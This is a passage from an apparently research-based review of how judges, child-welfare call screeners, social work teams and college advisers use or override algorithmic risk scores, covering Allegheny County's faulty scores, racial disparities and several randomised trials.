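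The leniency to young people fits the courts' long-standing view that they are more impulsive and less to blame, and so deserve mercy. Virginia's tool, however, treated youth as a major risk factor. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. If every low-risk defendant had avoided jail and prison, the incarceration rate among eligible defendants would have been 19 points lower. If those facing prison had instead received a year in jail, it would have been 7 points lower. In practice, the tool raised young people's chance of incarceration relative to older people's by about 4 points. If judges had always followed it, the rise would have been 8 to 16 points, depending on the version of the simulation. *The Overstated Cost of AI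 Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes another drawback from the published study, "a small increase in recidivism".

If judges were showing mercy to young defendants, whether that was justified depends partly on how much extra crime it led to. The simulation does not isolate this effect, because strict adherence to the scores would also have reversed judges' harsh overrides of low-risk defendants, who were often older.

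Judges may have produced this pattern because they underestimated how often young people reoffend, not because they were being merciful. A court could find out by asking judges to write down their own estimate of the risk before choosing a sentence. Those estimates would show whether a judge who gave probation to a high-scoring defendant was disputing the score or accepting the risk.

Even if leniency toward young defendants was justified, the other overrides would not be. The same discretion allowed judges to give Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with similar scores. Strict adherence to the tool would not clearly have reduced racial disparities, because its simulated effect on the racial gap in incarceration ranged from narrowing it by 2 points to widening it by 3. Virginia could also have built leniency into the tool by giving young defendants fewer points or setting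 a more generous threshold for people under 23. Judges would then need to override the score for youth only to account for differences in maturity between defendants of the same age.

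## Whether child welfare call screeners notice wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test directly whether people notice wrong risk scores. For 17 months after the county's child protection hotline adopted its risk score in August 2016, the software often displayed a miscalculated score. Researchers later compared the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen. Researchers studying judges and probation officers usually can't run this test because they can't tell which scores were wrong.

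### What the screener sees

The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, whatever the score. Staff have a choice only about the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. These made up 85 per cent of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

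A caller tells the screener what has happened, to which child, and who is looking after the child. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes a score from the county's records of past events, including earlier reports, arrests, mental health treatment and stays in foster care. The county meant the score to be most useful when the call is too vague to settle whether to investigate. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the screener gathers the facts, recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

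The first version of the tool, in use until November 2018, contained two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Staff saw only the highest of the resulting scores, which ranged from 1 to 20, with no explanation. A foster care score of 18 or more for any child triggered the "mandatory screen-in" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. They could depart from a lower score without special approval.

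The county has since updated the tool more than once. The second version stopped using records of public assistance and began using birth records. The county also added an opposite default, which recommends closing the report when a family has a low score and no young children. The screener can reject this recommendation without a supervisor's approval. When either default applies, the screen shows a notice instead of a score.

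### The faulty scores

When the software looked up a family's history, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool might count no earlier reports about a mother who had three. Some scores were also out of date because the people involved in a case had changed roles, for example when investigators identified a different adult as the alleged abuser.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the later of two papers with that title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the displayed score with the correctly calculated one in 10,946 reports. The displayed score was correct in 22 per cent of them, too low in 53 per cent and too high in 24 per cent. Even a correctly calculated score may not capture the true danger to the child. Most errors were small, but they often changed whether a report was flagged. The software failed to flag 1,958 of the 2,849 reports it should have flagged,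 and flagged only 41 by mistake.

In the original paper, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports and compared cases with similar displayed scores. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff screened in (sent for investigation) almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Staff seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The investigators who visited the families did not see the score, so it could not have influenced what they found.

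Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They screened in 66 per cent of all flagged reports but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

The later paper adds 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool arrived, and the comparison shows that the score did influence staff. With the tool, they screened in 77 per cent of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the others, down from 61 per cent. (The original paper gives lower rates, from a somewhat different selection of reports, but the same pattern.) The share of investigations that ended with the county offering services also rose, from 14 to 17 per cent, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 per cent.

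Fogliato and colleagues then compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. The odds that staff investigated were about 70 per cent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If staff had relied on the displayed score, they would have investigated fewer of the cases with scores that were too low. The families in these cases were probably in more danger than the correct score implied, because investigations of them were also much more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

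The 41 mistaken flags are more worrying because staff still seem to have investigated these families more often than similar families without a flag, even though they overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones. Those investigations also led to services less often. If this pattern is real, staff relied too much on the software, sending investigators to homes because of a flag. But with so few cases, the result could be chance.

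### Resisting an error without noticing it

Staff could have produced most of these results without suspecting that any score was wrong. A false zero lowers the count only for a family that has something on file, so the families with scores that were too low were likely to have long records, which staff could read in the county's database. A screener who saw three earlier reports and recommended an investigation before running the tool could have kept to her recommendation without realising that the score was too low.

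Staff don't seem to have recognised the fault itself. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that staff might have if the tool had listed the facts behind each score, since a screener would then have seen "0 earlier reports" beside a file containing three. But they warn that screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. Many staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and recruits who have always had a score might check less.

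The study is good evidence that experienced staff with access to the original records can limit the harm done by bad data. It is a large-scale version of Meehl's broken leg case, in which the reviewer had a solid fact that the formula lacked. The study doesn't show that staff improve on correctly calculated scores. A screener who raises a correct score because of the three earlier reports is double-counting, which federal probation officers often did too. To improve on a correct score, she needs to know something that is not in the records, such as what the caller said.

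Evidence on these ordinary overrides is inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months. They counted a closed report as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff were right for 46.5 per cent.

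The county then supplied better data and advised the researchers to select cases differently. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. This time staff were right in 50.4 per cent of cases and the rule in 48.4 per cent, which reversed the earlier order. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure would be unreliable even with perfect data, because investigations make foster care placements more likely.

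### What staff said about their reasons

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff said they judged the whole situation and adjusted for factors the tool could not include. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one case in which a worker looked through the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

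The worker may be wrong about that as a forecast. An old prison sentence could still make a foster care placement within two years more likely, and the tool's designers could check whether it does. But the worker was asking whether the child was safe now. Cheng and colleagues argue that the tool was built for a different goal from the one staff have, so measuring staff by its predictions judges them on a task they weren't trying to do. This is a fair objection to the accuracy figures, but a different test is needed to show whether staff's decisions protect children.

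The interviews suggest that staff had little basis for deciding when to trust the score. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that the county had told screeners very little about how the tool worked. Screeners found some of its scores surprising and thought it unreliable, and they made a group "game" of trying to understand it. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), by members of the same research group, concludes that this lack of training limited how well staff could match their reliance on the tool to its quality.

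Staff also could not learn much from experience. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before screeners had the tool, they did not find out what happened to the families whose reports they had handled, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Without this feedback, a screener could wrongly dismiss the same kind of report for years.

Workers elsewhere may use scores in similar ways. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. They did not object to algorithms on principle. When they disagreed with a score, they seldom changed their decisions to fit it, and they said that it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context. A worker could make these criticisms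 whether she had noticed a real error or just disliked the score, so they don't show which overrides were sound.

### Race and the choice of baseline

Two groups of researchers say that Allegheny County narrowed the gap between how often it investigates Black and white families, but one group credits the workers and the other credits the tool. They can both be right because they measure the change from different baselines.

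Cheng and colleagues compare decisions by staff who have the score with decisions based on the score alone. Their score-only rule, which investigates at 15 or above, would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 62 per cent and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who have the score with staff before the tool existed. The table gives the gap from each study in percentage points.

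| Study | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, with the county's newer data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

The gap was widest under the score alone in every study that estimated this. Fogliato and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they had the score select the same share of reports as staff did. In the newer data used by Stapleton and colleagues, following the score alone would have meant investigating many more children than staff did, which could affect the gap.

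A tool could narrow the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children even if it would widen that gap when deciding alone, because the gap has two parts. Black children have high scores more often than white children, and before the tool, staff also investigated Black children more often than white children with the same score. Suppose that 60 of 100 Black children and 40 of 100 white children have high scores. The table gives invented percentages of each group that the county investigates.

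| | High score: Black / white | Low score: Black / white | All: Black / white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 65 / 55 | 55 / 45 | 61 / 49 | 12 |
| Staff with the tool | 70 / 66 | 50 / 46 | 62 / 54 | 8 |
| Score alone | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 40 | 20 |

When staff use the tool, they treat children with the same score more alike, which narrows the gap between the two groups. They also pay closer attention to the score, which widens the gap, but by less. If the score alone determined decisions, children with the same score would be treated identically, but the difference in scores between the groups would have its full effect.

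The narrower racial gap that Cheng and colleagues found does not by itself show good judgement, because overrides unrelated to race also tend to shrink a gap that the score creates. In the data used by Fogliato and colleagues, the score alone would have screened in 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of the others. Suppose staff had followed the score half the time and screened in a random 57 per cent of the remaining reports, close to their actual overall rate. They would have screened in 61.5 per cent of reports involving Black children and 54 per cent of the others, close to the actual figures of 62 and 53 per cent. The evidence from the faulty scores does suggest that staff chose better than they would have at random.

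Fogliato and colleagues also found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one race than for the other. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, overrode lenient advice more often for Black defendants.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found evidence that the tool itself narrowed the gap. Across 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019, the gap fell by 3.3 points after the tool arrived, with the largest fall, 6 points, among reports with scores from 18 to 20. Individual screeners also differed less from one another, as those with the widest racial gaps moved closer to their colleagues.

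How far the gap fell depends partly on which years count as "before". The other studies begin in 2015 and find little or no change, while Rittenhouse and colleagues begin in 2010. In their yearly figures, the overall gap fell when the tool arrived and then rose part of the way back, although the fall lasted for high-scoring reports. The county may also have changed in other ways that affected Black and white families differently. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

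They believe that the default to investigate high-scoring reports caused much of the improvement. The 17 months of faulty scores cast some doubt on this, because staff screened in reports that deserved a flag about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. The need for a supervisor's approval may therefore have mattered less than the high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, but more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing.

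A narrower gap is an improvement only if the wider gap did not reflect real differences in the danger children faced. To test this, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the gap between Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if the county did not investigate. That gap fell from 8.8–10.4 percentage points to 6.2–7.2. The county also missed fewer serious cases. The share of all reports involving white children that the county closed, but where a child entered foster care within six months, fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent. For reports involving Black children, it fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent.

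The racial gap in foster care placements within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To account for other changes in the county, the researchers compared these reports with allegations of abuse, which the county always investigates. The statistical evidence for this drop is weak. All these measures count a foster care placement as a sign of danger, although the officials who order placements may be biased too.

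### Criticism and the county's reply

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has been among the tool's main critics. Its 2021 survey found that 26 states had considered predictive software for child welfare and that 11 were using it. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, summarise a later critique of the Allegheny tool by Marissa Gerchick of the ACLU and colleagues. Gerchick's team argues that the designers made policy without democratic oversight when they made technical choices. The team also argues that scoring families on facts they can't change, such as their history with public agencies, reinforces past discrimination.

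They also object that showing one score for a whole household makes people "risky by association". Suppose a caller is worried about a toddler, but the highest score belongs to his teenage half-brother, who has been in foster care. The screener sees a score of 16 and can't tell from the screen which child it describes. She can override the score only if she works out that it has little to do with the toddler.

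Cheng and colleagues report that other critics, including the political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the advocacy group National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, fear the tool could one day make decisions by itself, perhaps to save money. The county replies that it never uses the tool to fully automate a decision. Staff behaviour supports this, since they closed the reports of 21 per cent of children whose scores called for a mandatory investigation. But the reply doesn't address Gerchick and colleagues' criticisms of what the score contains and who chose it.

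Concern about racial disparities led Oregon to stop using its tool in 2022 and contributed to California's decision to abandon a planned one. Allegheny County was still using its tool when Rittenhouse and colleagues published their study in July 2026. The hotline had been using the third version, then the latest, since 2019.

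## Randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

Staff in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores, but that does not show whether children are safer when staff see correct ones. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which reports of maltreatment come with a score. In the most detailed trial of this kind, Grimon and Mills found that children in a large Colorado county had fewer hospital visits for injuries when their social workers could consult a score.

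### Fewer injuries in Colorado

Three or four teams of about six social workers meet in the county each weekday morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. During the trial, from November 2020 to March 2022, each team first heard the caller's allegation, and then one member looked the report up in the scoring software. For randomly chosen families, the software showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and highlighted the highest, while for other families it showed no score. The team then talked until they agreed on what to do. Teams could ignore the score, and managers did not check whether they used it, but the teams wrote it down for at least 73 per cent of the children with an available score.

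The score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The likelihood was under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. The score was based mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency and did not include the new allegation.

The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams with and without the score each investigated about 30 per cent of the children. But children whose teams had access to the score made 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, counting from 30 days after the report. The difference was 0.034 visits per child, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.065, or very roughly 2 to 40 per cent. A 95 per cent interval, the more usual standard, would just include zero. The evidence is somewhat firmer for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated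 with maltreatment, such as urgent admissions and deliberate injuries. The index was 0.050 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.009 to 0.091.

In the January 2025 version of their study, Grimon and Mills reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries. That version counted only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, so that each had at least eight months in which a hospital visit could occur. The later version counts all 4,681. Some of the added children had only a few months of hospital records, and the county gave every team access to the scores once the trial ended. Both would weaken any measured effect. The later version's smaller figure is still safer to quote, because the researchers had not planned to leave out children reported after the first year.

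Much of the benefit seems to come from preventing severe harm to a small number of children. Access to the score prevented about two-thirds of the cases in the worst 1 per cent of the index, which the earlier version put at about 20 children. When the researchers counted whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, the index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Sparing 20 children severe harm would be worth a great deal, but a result that depends on so few could be quite different if another county repeated the trial.

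A coding error also disturbed the random assignment. It overwrote the original group assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. An attempted repair then made large groups of siblings with no recorded mother more likely to get the score. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of being assigned to the group without it, instead of one in two. The researchers adjusted for the number of siblings, and the two groups were similar on recorded facts such as earlier hospital visits, so the error probably did not produce the result.

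### Better choices at the same score

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see the score than when they couldn't.

Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 6 per cent of the children that teams chose for investigation without it and 11 per cent of those that teams chose with it. Hospital records, which the teams could not see, also suggest that the score improved their choices. Among children who scored 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to choose those who had suffered less harm in the previous six months, but teams with the score did not.

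The children whom teams did not investigate also fared better when the score was available, by 0.06 standard deviations. Because assignment was random, the groups with and without scores were in about equal danger at the start. If the uninvestigated children in the group with scores were safer to begin with, the investigated children in that group must have been in more danger than their counterparts in the other group. That gap would be about 0.14 standard deviations, larger than 0.06 because teams investigated fewer than half as many children as they left alone. Yet the overall fall in harm implies that the investigated children ended up no worse than their counterparts, which suggests that the visits protected them.

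This comparison is imperfect because some families whom the teams did not investigate still received a visitor or a voluntary service, and callers reported about two in five of the children again during the trial. But Grimon and Mills found no clear change in the use of those services, and got similar, though less precise, results for children whom the county never investigated during the trial.

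They believe that the score summed up each family's history and so freed the teams to weigh the new allegation. In their model, a child has a true risk $r$, but the team perceives only $m = r + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The team's best estimate lies between what it perceives and the average risk of all reported children, $\alpha$:

$$E[r \mid m] = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{V(r)}{V(r)+V(\varepsilon)}$$

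$V$ stands for variance, so $\gamma$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. Suppose the average risk is 10, true risk has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 12. Then $\gamma$ is 0.25, and a team that perceives a risk of 18 should estimate 12. If a summary of the family's history cuts the variance of the noise to 4, $\gamma$ rises to 0.5, and the team should estimate 14 for the same perceived risk. The team can then tell an endangered child from an average one more easily, even if it investigates no more families.

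The model assumes that a score reduces noise, so it cannot test that mechanism, but notes from the meetings offer some evidence for it. Teams with the score were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, up from 59 per cent, and 4 points more likely to use words about time such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", up from 65 per cent. The meetings did not become noticeably shorter, so the teams apparently spent any time they saved on other parts of the case. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

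Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, simply reminded the teams to think about family history. If so, a checklist might have worked as well, but no group in the trial received one.

### Would the score alone have done better?

No group in the trial had to follow the score, so Grimon and Mills used the records of children whose teams worked without it to estimate the results of investigating the 30 per cent with the highest scores. They compared these children with those the teams chose to investigate.

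| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the recorded harm | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

The assumption in the top right favours the score because it assumes that cancelling the teams' investigations does no harm. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation, $R$. They set each child's harm to $y - R$, where $y$ is the recorded harm, but never below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits. Most children had few such visits or none, so no value of $R$ could reduce their recorded harm by much.

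For any benefit from investigation below one standard deviation, harm was lower with teams that had the score than in this best case for the score alone. A benefit of one standard deviation would be huge, about twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children in the trial. But the difference between the teams and the best case could be due to chance. The estimate also uses the same benefit for every investigation and leaves out the burden on families that did not need one.

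The comparison makes it unlikely that automatic decisions would have been much better than the teams' decisions, but it doesn't prove that they would have been worse. There is reasonably good evidence that the teams did better with the score than without it. Complementarity also requires that they did better than the score could have done alone, which is plausible but uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also examined whether teams should have investigated more of the high-scoring children. Not investigating such a child is a lenient override if one treats a high score as advice to investigate. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, but only 0.1 above when they had it. The researchers conclude that requiring teams to investigate the highest scores could have protected children when teams had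 no score, but would have added little when they had it.

That conclusion assumes that later harm to a child fairly indicates how much an investigation could have helped. It also depends on a small number of children with the top score, and the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 has a p-value of 0.07. Still, it is some of the best evidence in any sector that people can choose well which high scores to disregard. The county made this easier by leaving the current allegation out of the score, so every team had important information that the score did not use.

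The findings on race are much less certain. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and access to the score closed nearly all of that gap. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black. The analysis that Grimon and Mills had planned in advance used the full range of scores instead of dividing them into high and low. In that analysis, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance.

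### More placements and fewer later reports

Scores can also guide decisions after an investigation has begun. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) tested this in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and in the trial some received a risk score alongside the usual case records.

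Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted on high scores. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

A fall in later reports is hard to interpret when more children have been removed from home. Suppose that callers would report 50 of 100 high-risk children again if all of them stayed with their parents. The agency places ten of the children in foster care, chosen without regard to how much danger they are in, and nobody reports those ten again. Later reports fall from 50 to 45, although the 90 children still at home are no safer. The number of reports would be the same whether foster care protected the ten from serious abuse or separated them from their parents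 for no good reason.

Services, like investigations, can lead to more reports, which would push the measure in the opposite direction. A fall in reports about children who stayed at home would therefore be stronger evidence that they were safer. But reports might also fall because parents avoid professionals for fear of being reported again.

Many reports do not concern serious danger. Allegheny County's tool stopped predicting further reports after its first version. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explains that a high predicted chance of another report did not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect. Hospital records would be a better measure than reports because they cover children in foster care as well as those at home.

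The Northampton trial therefore provides good evidence that a score can direct an agency's attention to the children it ranks highest, but weaker evidence that those children became safer. It also provides little evidence about overrides, because any improvement could have come from supervisors following the score, choosing well when to depart from it, or both.

### Scores that changed few decisions

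Two other studies found that teams who saw a score made much the same decisions as before. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one report, to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced.

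With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and handled more of their investigations through a less intrusive procedure. Their decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects on low-risk reports were small and faded after the early months. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that established routines and workers' discretion limited the score's influence.

This was not a randomised trial. The comparison is sound only if morning and afternoon decisions would have changed in the same way without the tool. Staff who attended both kinds of meeting might also have applied what they learned from the scores in meetings without scores, which would shrink the difference between morning and afternoon even if the tool still influenced decisions.

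If the fading was real, it might also explain why children who joined the Colorado trial in its last quarter showed no benefit. Grimon and Mills suggest that there was too little time to observe these children's hospital visits, but teams losing interest in the score would have produced the same pattern.

*Algorithms and Decision-Making* (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025) reports the other study, a randomised trial in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. The trial randomised teams rather than families, so a family could have a score for one report and none for the next, which makes any lasting effect on a child difficult to detect.

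Wildeman and three co-authors analysed caseworkers' discussions of 207 reports in 41 of this trial's meetings. Workers in this county read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and formed a view before they looked at the score. Sometimes they guessed the score first, as a game. They accepted scores that matched the team's view, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. When a score differed from their view, they looked for reasons why it might be wrong.

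Some of those reasons were good. In one case, the workers thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. In several others, the family was already working with a social worker or a substance abuse counsellor. Other reasons were guesses about the software. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

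Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts it could not explain. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues who were already looking into the family. One worker, surprised by a score, said "it doesn't really actually change my mind".

A trial has little chance of detecting effects this small. Suppose that teams would investigate 30 of every 100 reports without a score, and that the score leads them to investigate 2 more. Researchers would need roughly 8,000 reports in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Douglas County trial was too small to detect such effects reliably, so its weak results don't show that the score was useless.

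### Why the results differ

| Place | Who decided | When they saw the score | Main measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county | Teams of about six, before any investigation | Before discussing the case | Hospital visits | Fewer injuries with no more investigations |
| Northampton County | Supervisors, during investigations | Alongside the case records | Placements, services and later reports | More intervention for the highest-risk children and fewer later reports |
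| Large western county | Teams of up to four, before any investigation | In morning meetings only | Decisions | Fewer investigations of low-risk reports, at first |
| Douglas County | Teams, before any investigation | After forming an initial view | Decisions | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how often teams investigated children at each score, they would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing. If they had used later reports, as Baron and colleagues did, they would have found a 5 per cent fall that chance could explain. They found the benefit only in hospital records. Children in Douglas County and the western county might have benefited similarly without any visible change in how often teams investigated children with high or low scores.

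When workers saw the score probably mattered too. The Colorado teams saw it before they discussed the case, so it could shape their discussion. Workers in Douglas County had already made up their minds when they saw it, and they treated a conflicting score as something to explain away. No trial has randomly varied the order, so this explanation is untested.

The information available to the workers explains little by itself. In all three counties that used the score to decide whether to investigate, the score did not take the new allegation into account, but the teams could read it. The workers differed in how well they understood this, which matters because a worker who doesn't know what a score includes can't tell whether she is counting the same information twice. Those in Grimon and Mills's trial had helped to design the tool and knew what it left out. Douglas County gave its workers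 three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

Larger teams might also use scores better, because their members can share the reading of files and challenge one another. Grimon and Mills found a somewhat larger benefit in larger teams, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. In Northampton County, supervisors made the decisions later in the process, when they could directly affect whether a child received services or entered foster care. Changing those decisions was therefore more likely to affect the child, for better or worse, than changing a decision about whether to begin an investigation.

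Some of the evaluators had ties to the tools' developers. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand, where Rhema Vaithianathan works, developed the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial and helped to develop the one in Douglas County. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but their trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan helped to lead, and her centre supplied the scores and carried out the random assignment. Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance and listed where they departed from them. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning meetings, which found small effects that faded. Wildeman and his co-authors did not help to develop the Douglas County tool.

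## Teachers, advisers and admissions staff who depart from a score

There is less evidence about overrides in education than in courts or child protection, because schools seldom record them. A federal probation officer has to justify an override in writing, but a counsellor who ignores a flag usually leaves no record of doing so. Researchers who studied Wisconsin's dropout flags lacked data on what schools did after a flag appeared. The best evidence comes from college advising, course and track placement, grading and university admissions. None of these studies compares staff who can override a score with a system that follows the score automatically, so each tests only part of the argument for human review.

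### What advisers know that the software lacks

Advisers talk to students, so they can learn things that databases don't record. *Discretion in the Loop* uses records from a trial at Georgia State University to test whether advisers act on what they learn. The university randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to ordinary advising or to a more intensive programme. In the intensive programme, software flagged students at academic risk, and specially trained advisers reviewed their degree plans and intervened early.

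After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7 per cent. But the trial can't show whether the software, the advisers or their lighter caseloads caused the increase. Each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, half the university's usual number. Ten other institutions in the trial had no significant gains, and many of them struggled to keep caseloads that low.

The researchers, two of whom work at Georgia State, had no record of the risk scores that advisers saw, so they couldn't identify overrides. They looked instead for signs that advisers were using private information. Advisers had logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting, such as recommending a schedule of courses or warning a student about slow progress towards a degree.

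The researchers paired students whose recorded facts at enrolment, such as school marks and family finances, were nearly identical. Suppose that Ana and Ben are such a pair, and that an adviser warns Ana but not Ben. If the adviser has no private information and the warning has no effect, it is equally likely to have gone to the student who later gets the lower marks or to the other one. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

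$$A \perp Y \mid X$$

which means that among students with the same recorded facts $X$, the adviser's action $A$ is unrelated to the later outcome $Y$. A computer made many copies of the records and tossed a virtual coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two students' actions. If the real actions predict outcomes better than the actions in nearly all the shuffled copies, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also looked for actions that predicted bad outcomes, because a good adviser gives some kinds of help mainly to students in trouble.

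Five of the 20 kinds of help passed the test. Students tended to get higher marks than the students they were paired with if their advisers worked on a degree plan with them, and lower marks if their advisers corrected their schedule, warned them about their progress or asked them to book an appointment. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to return the next term.

These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the analysis, which is the basis for the estimate that advisers plausibly used private information to target two in three of their actions. The researchers didn't assess each action separately, so all the warnings, for example, would count towards the two-thirds even if advisers had used private information for only a quarter of them.

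Passing the test also does not prove that the advisers helped anyone. The researchers call an action expertly targeted only if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm lacked, and it works better because that fact is true. An action that meets all three conditions will pass the test unless two effects cancel exactly, but an action can also pass without meeting them. An adviser who knows nothing special might hand out warnings at random and discourage the students who get them. Another might correctly sense that a student is in trouble and call him in, but fail to help him. In both cases the action would predict low marks. The researchers prove that no one can distinguish such cases from real expertise using only recorded facts, actions and outcomes.

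They therefore also read the advisers' notes. Some describe facts like Meehl's broken leg. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Advisers also treated similar requests differently. One let a student postpone a maths course because the student planned to take it in the summer, while another urged a student who only wanted a break from maths to take it on time.

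Other reasons in the notes were less private. Of the 166 reasons the researchers found for asking a student to book an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement. Typically the student had missed an appointment, which software could count, or had never made one. Some advisers recommended a schedule because the student had asked for one, and a student who asks about next term's courses is probably planning to return anyway.

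The test also compared advisers with an algorithm that used only what the university had recorded when the student enrolled. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor marks would seem to be using private information, although a working alert system may well include those marks. The share of actions based on information such a system lacks could therefore be much lower than two-thirds.

A conference summary of *Discretion in the Loop* also reports that one style of advising drew out more information about students' lives and was associated with better graduation rates. This fits the idea that advisers' knowledge matters, but advisers who use that style may also differ in other ways.

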